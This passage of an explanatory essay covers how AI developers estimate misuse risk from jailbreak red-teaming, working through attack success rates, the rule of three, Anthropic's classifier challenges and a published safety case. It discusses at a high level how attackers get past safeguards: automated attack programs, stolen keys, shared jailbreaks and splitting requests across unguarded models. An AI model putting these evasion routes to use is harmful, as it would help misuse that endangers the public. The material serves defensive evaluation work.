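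Anthropic could isolate the classifiers' effect by running the old and new versions on the same live requests and comparing what each would block. The old version wouldn't need to control real traffic, so the comparison wouldn't cause extra leaks. But it wouldn't show how attackers would adapt, because they would see only one version's responses.

Attempts to extract hidden reasoning are also unusually easy to measure, because companies that copy models send huge numbers of requests. But very few people try to build a biological weapon with a chatbot, and a developer can't wait for enough attempts to calculate a success rate.

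### Expected successes and the chance of at least one

Without live data, a developer has to build a forecast from tests on different kinds of attacker. Suppose group g makes up a share w_g of all attackers, and ASR_g is the share of that group who succeed. The expected success rate is then:

expected ASR = Σ w_g × ASR_g

The chance that anyone succeeds is a different quantity. If group g has n_g members who succeed or fail independently, it is:

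P(at least one success) = 1 − Π (1 − ASR_g)^n_g

Here Π means multiplying over all the groups. For example, suppose 1,000 people try to get the shop's discount code in a month:

| Group | People | Chance that each succeeds | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious customers | 900 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 59% |
| Practised jailbreakers | 95 | 2% | 1.9 | 85% |
| People with an attack program and stolen accounts | 5 | 40% | 2.0 | 92% |
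| Everyone | 1,000 | 0.48% on average | 4.8 | 99.5% |

The shop can truthfully report that fewer than one attacker in 200 succeeds, even though the code is almost certain to leak. If the first person to get the code posts it online, the shop needs to know the chance of at least one success. If each attacker has to obtain a refund separately, the expected number of successes is more useful.

The five people with programs are 0.5% of the attackers but account for 42% of the expected successes. A forecast based on a red team that resembled only the curious customers would be one success a month instead of nearly five. The forecast is therefore very sensitive to the size of the smallest group, which developers know least about. With ten people with programs instead of five, the expected total would rise from 4.8 to 6.8.

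The mix of attackers can also make a live ASR misleading. Say the shop starts requiring a login and 95% of the curious customers lose interest. The expected number of successes falls from 4.8 to 3.9, but only 145 attackers remain, so the success rate rises from 0.48% to 2.7%. The shop is safer, although its ASR is more than five times as high. Conversely, many clumsy attackers can arrive and lower the rate while the dangerous ones carry on as before.

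The weakest assumption in the second formula is that attackers succeed or fail independently. If all five people bought the same program, they might all succeed or all fail. Their expected number of successes would still be 2.0, but the chance of at least one success would fall from 92% to 40%. When attackers share tools, successes are more likely to cluster, so a month without a successful attack is weaker evidence that the defence works.

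### What zero successes rule out

Red-teamers often fail to break a well-defended system at all. Their ASR is then zero, but the true rate probably isn't. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no successes comes from setting this equal to 0.05. For small p, the answer is close to:

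p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 30 testers fail to get the discount code, the shop can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 10% of such people would succeed. With 300 testers, the limit would be 1%.

How well red-team results predict attacks on deployed systems depends on what counts as one attempt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a complete universal jailbreak. If each hour counts as an attempt, the upper limit on the rate of success is three per 1,700 hours, or about one in 570. Equally skilled real attackers could therefore still find up to 18 in a combined 10,000 hours.

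A red-teamer may need dozens of hours to finish one attack, though, so each hour shouldn't be counted as an independent attempt. Those who completed Anthropic's public challenge took 50 hours on average. If a serious attempt takes that long, 1,700 hours is only 34 attempts, and up to 9% of such attempts might succeed.

Two Anthropic exercises allow only a rough check of the rule, because they used different classifiers and questions. None of the 183 active participants in the first exercise succeeded, which gives an upper limit of 1.6% for the success rate. The rate in the later public challenge was within that limit, at 1.2% (four of 339). If Anthropic had divided by all 405 people it invited to the first exercise, the limit would have been 0.7%, below the later rate.

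The rule covers only attackers like those tested, facing the same system. Thirty failures by amateurs don't lower the upper limit for people with an attack program, which is still 100%. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic listed several ways deployment could differ from its tests. Attackers might want answers to easier questions, and they would probably adapt as classifiers like those tested became common. The classifiers in the final product were also smaller than the test versions and had to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to get past.

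Recruiting more testers of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Going from 300 to 3,000 testers lowers the limit from 1% to 0.1% for that group, but leaves it at 100% for everyone else. Once the limit for one group is low, a developer will usually learn more by testing with a different kind of attacker.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm people will do with it, which an ASR doesn't measure. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate that harm from an ASR. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in the paper is for an imaginary AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than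 $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that such a novice would need to make. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them despite its safeguards. Each answer scores from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer draws a curve of the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent on evasion.

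Bans would interrupt this work, so the developer measures them separately. When a red-teamer does something that would have got their account banned, the developer tells them so and adds time to their score. To set the amount, a second red team works out how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

The next step is to ask whether this extra time would stop anyone. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, and p(t) the chance of success for a novice who spends time t. The expected yearly damage is:

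R = a × D × (average of p(t) over the times novices are willing to spend)

The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (The printed formula for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for an unprotected one, apparently by mistake.)

The red-team results enter through the success curve for the protected assistant:

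p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day, so r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. E(r) is the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. A novice using the protected assistant therefore makes the same progress as one using an unprotected assistant, but takes longer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each day of useful work requires another day and a half of evasion. A novice who spends 100 days then gets 40 days of useful work, and has the same chance of success as someone who spends 40 days with an unprotected assistant.

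| Novice gives up after | Share of novices | Success, no assistant | Success, unprotected | Success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 50% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 100 days | 40% | 0.5% | 5% | 2% |
| 300 days | 10% | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Average | | 0.45% | 4% | 1.65% |

At 20 attempts a year, the expected number of successes a year is 0.09 with no assistant, 0.80 with an unprotected one and 0.33 with a protected one. The unprotected assistant adds 0.71 successes a year and the protected one 0.24, so the safeguards remove about two-thirds of the added risk. The developer would multiply 0.24 by the damage per success and release the model only if the result were below a threshold set in advance.

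Someone may publish a universal jailbreak after the release, which would reduce the evasion time to almost nothing. When Clymer and colleagues simulated this, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need months to carry out an attack. They therefore propose that the red team keep testing throughout deployment and also search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, and that the developer fix any serious problem or restrict access within one month.

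A month may not be enough time to fix some attacks. In its 2025 report, Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks within one to ten days, but allowed weeks to months for attacks that reveal a fundamental weakness. The developer would then have to restrict access while it worked on a better defence.

### Testing the safety case against real attackers

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that developers can make them all conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 suggest where that will be difficult. Most of these incidents are cyberattacks, while the safety case covers slower kinds of harm, so they test how widely the method applies more than they test the original example.

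The model holds the number of attempts per year fixed, so the assistant affects only how long an attempt takes. But easier attacks seem to attract more attackers, as the NCSC observed. If attempts in the invented example doubled to 40 a year, the protected assistant would add 0.48 successes instead of 0.24, with the same red-team results. A developer can enter a higher number of attempts to be safe, but has little evidence on how high it should be.

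Time is also a poor measure of effort when a program does the evading. In the cybersecurity comparison with outside experts, Anvil broke each of the 24 task-model pairs in at most three and a half hours, without needing a person to supervise it. The barrier for an attacker using such a program is the cost of computing and accounts. The developer could make the same argument in dollars instead of days, but would then need to know how much attackers are willing to spend.

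Another assumption is that novices send the protected assistant the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unprotected one. Attackers who use several models can send some of those requests elsewhere. In the example, if an unguarded model could handle half of the requests, evasion would take three-quarters of a day per useful day instead of one and a half, and a novice with 100 days would get 57 useful days instead of 40. The red team could measure this effect directly if the organisers let it use other models.

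The separate test of bans is less informative because real attackers can use stolen keys. Identity checks slow down an attacker who needs a new account, but not one with a stolen key, because the account's owner has already passed them. A red team can't legally steal keys, so Clymer and colleagues would have experts adjust the results for illegal methods. The adjustment could be large, and the experts would have little to base it on except incident reports.

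The safety case also requires red-teamers to be more competent on average than the novices they represent. A higher average isn't enough if attackers share jailbreaks. Only a handful of the hundreds of people in Anthropic's public challenge finished it, but one such person could give a working jailbreak to everyone else. The continuous search for published jailbreaks partly addresses this, but it can't find those that a small group keeps private.

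Clymer and colleagues leave open the question of fast attacks. Their one-month response works because the novice needs months. Some of the data thefts in Anthropic's report took hours, so the damage would be done long before the developer had improved a classifier. Safeguards against harms this fast have to work at the first attempt, because a promise to patch them later offers much less protection.

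Developers also disagree about whether to quantify such an argument. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that confident quantitative statements about catastrophic risk weren't feasible, and set itself a mostly qualitative standard of putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than none. They also warn that combining many cautious assumptions can produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

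The calculation is probably more useful for comparing options than for its final number. In it, for instance, halving the number of attempts reduces the added risk exactly as much as halving the damage from each, and better safeguards achieve little if most attackers have plenty of time. Although nobody can check the predicted number of catastrophes against experience, a developer can check the evasion time in the logs. If red-teamers needed 50 hours to get through the safeguards and real attackers needed only five, the risk estimate is too low.
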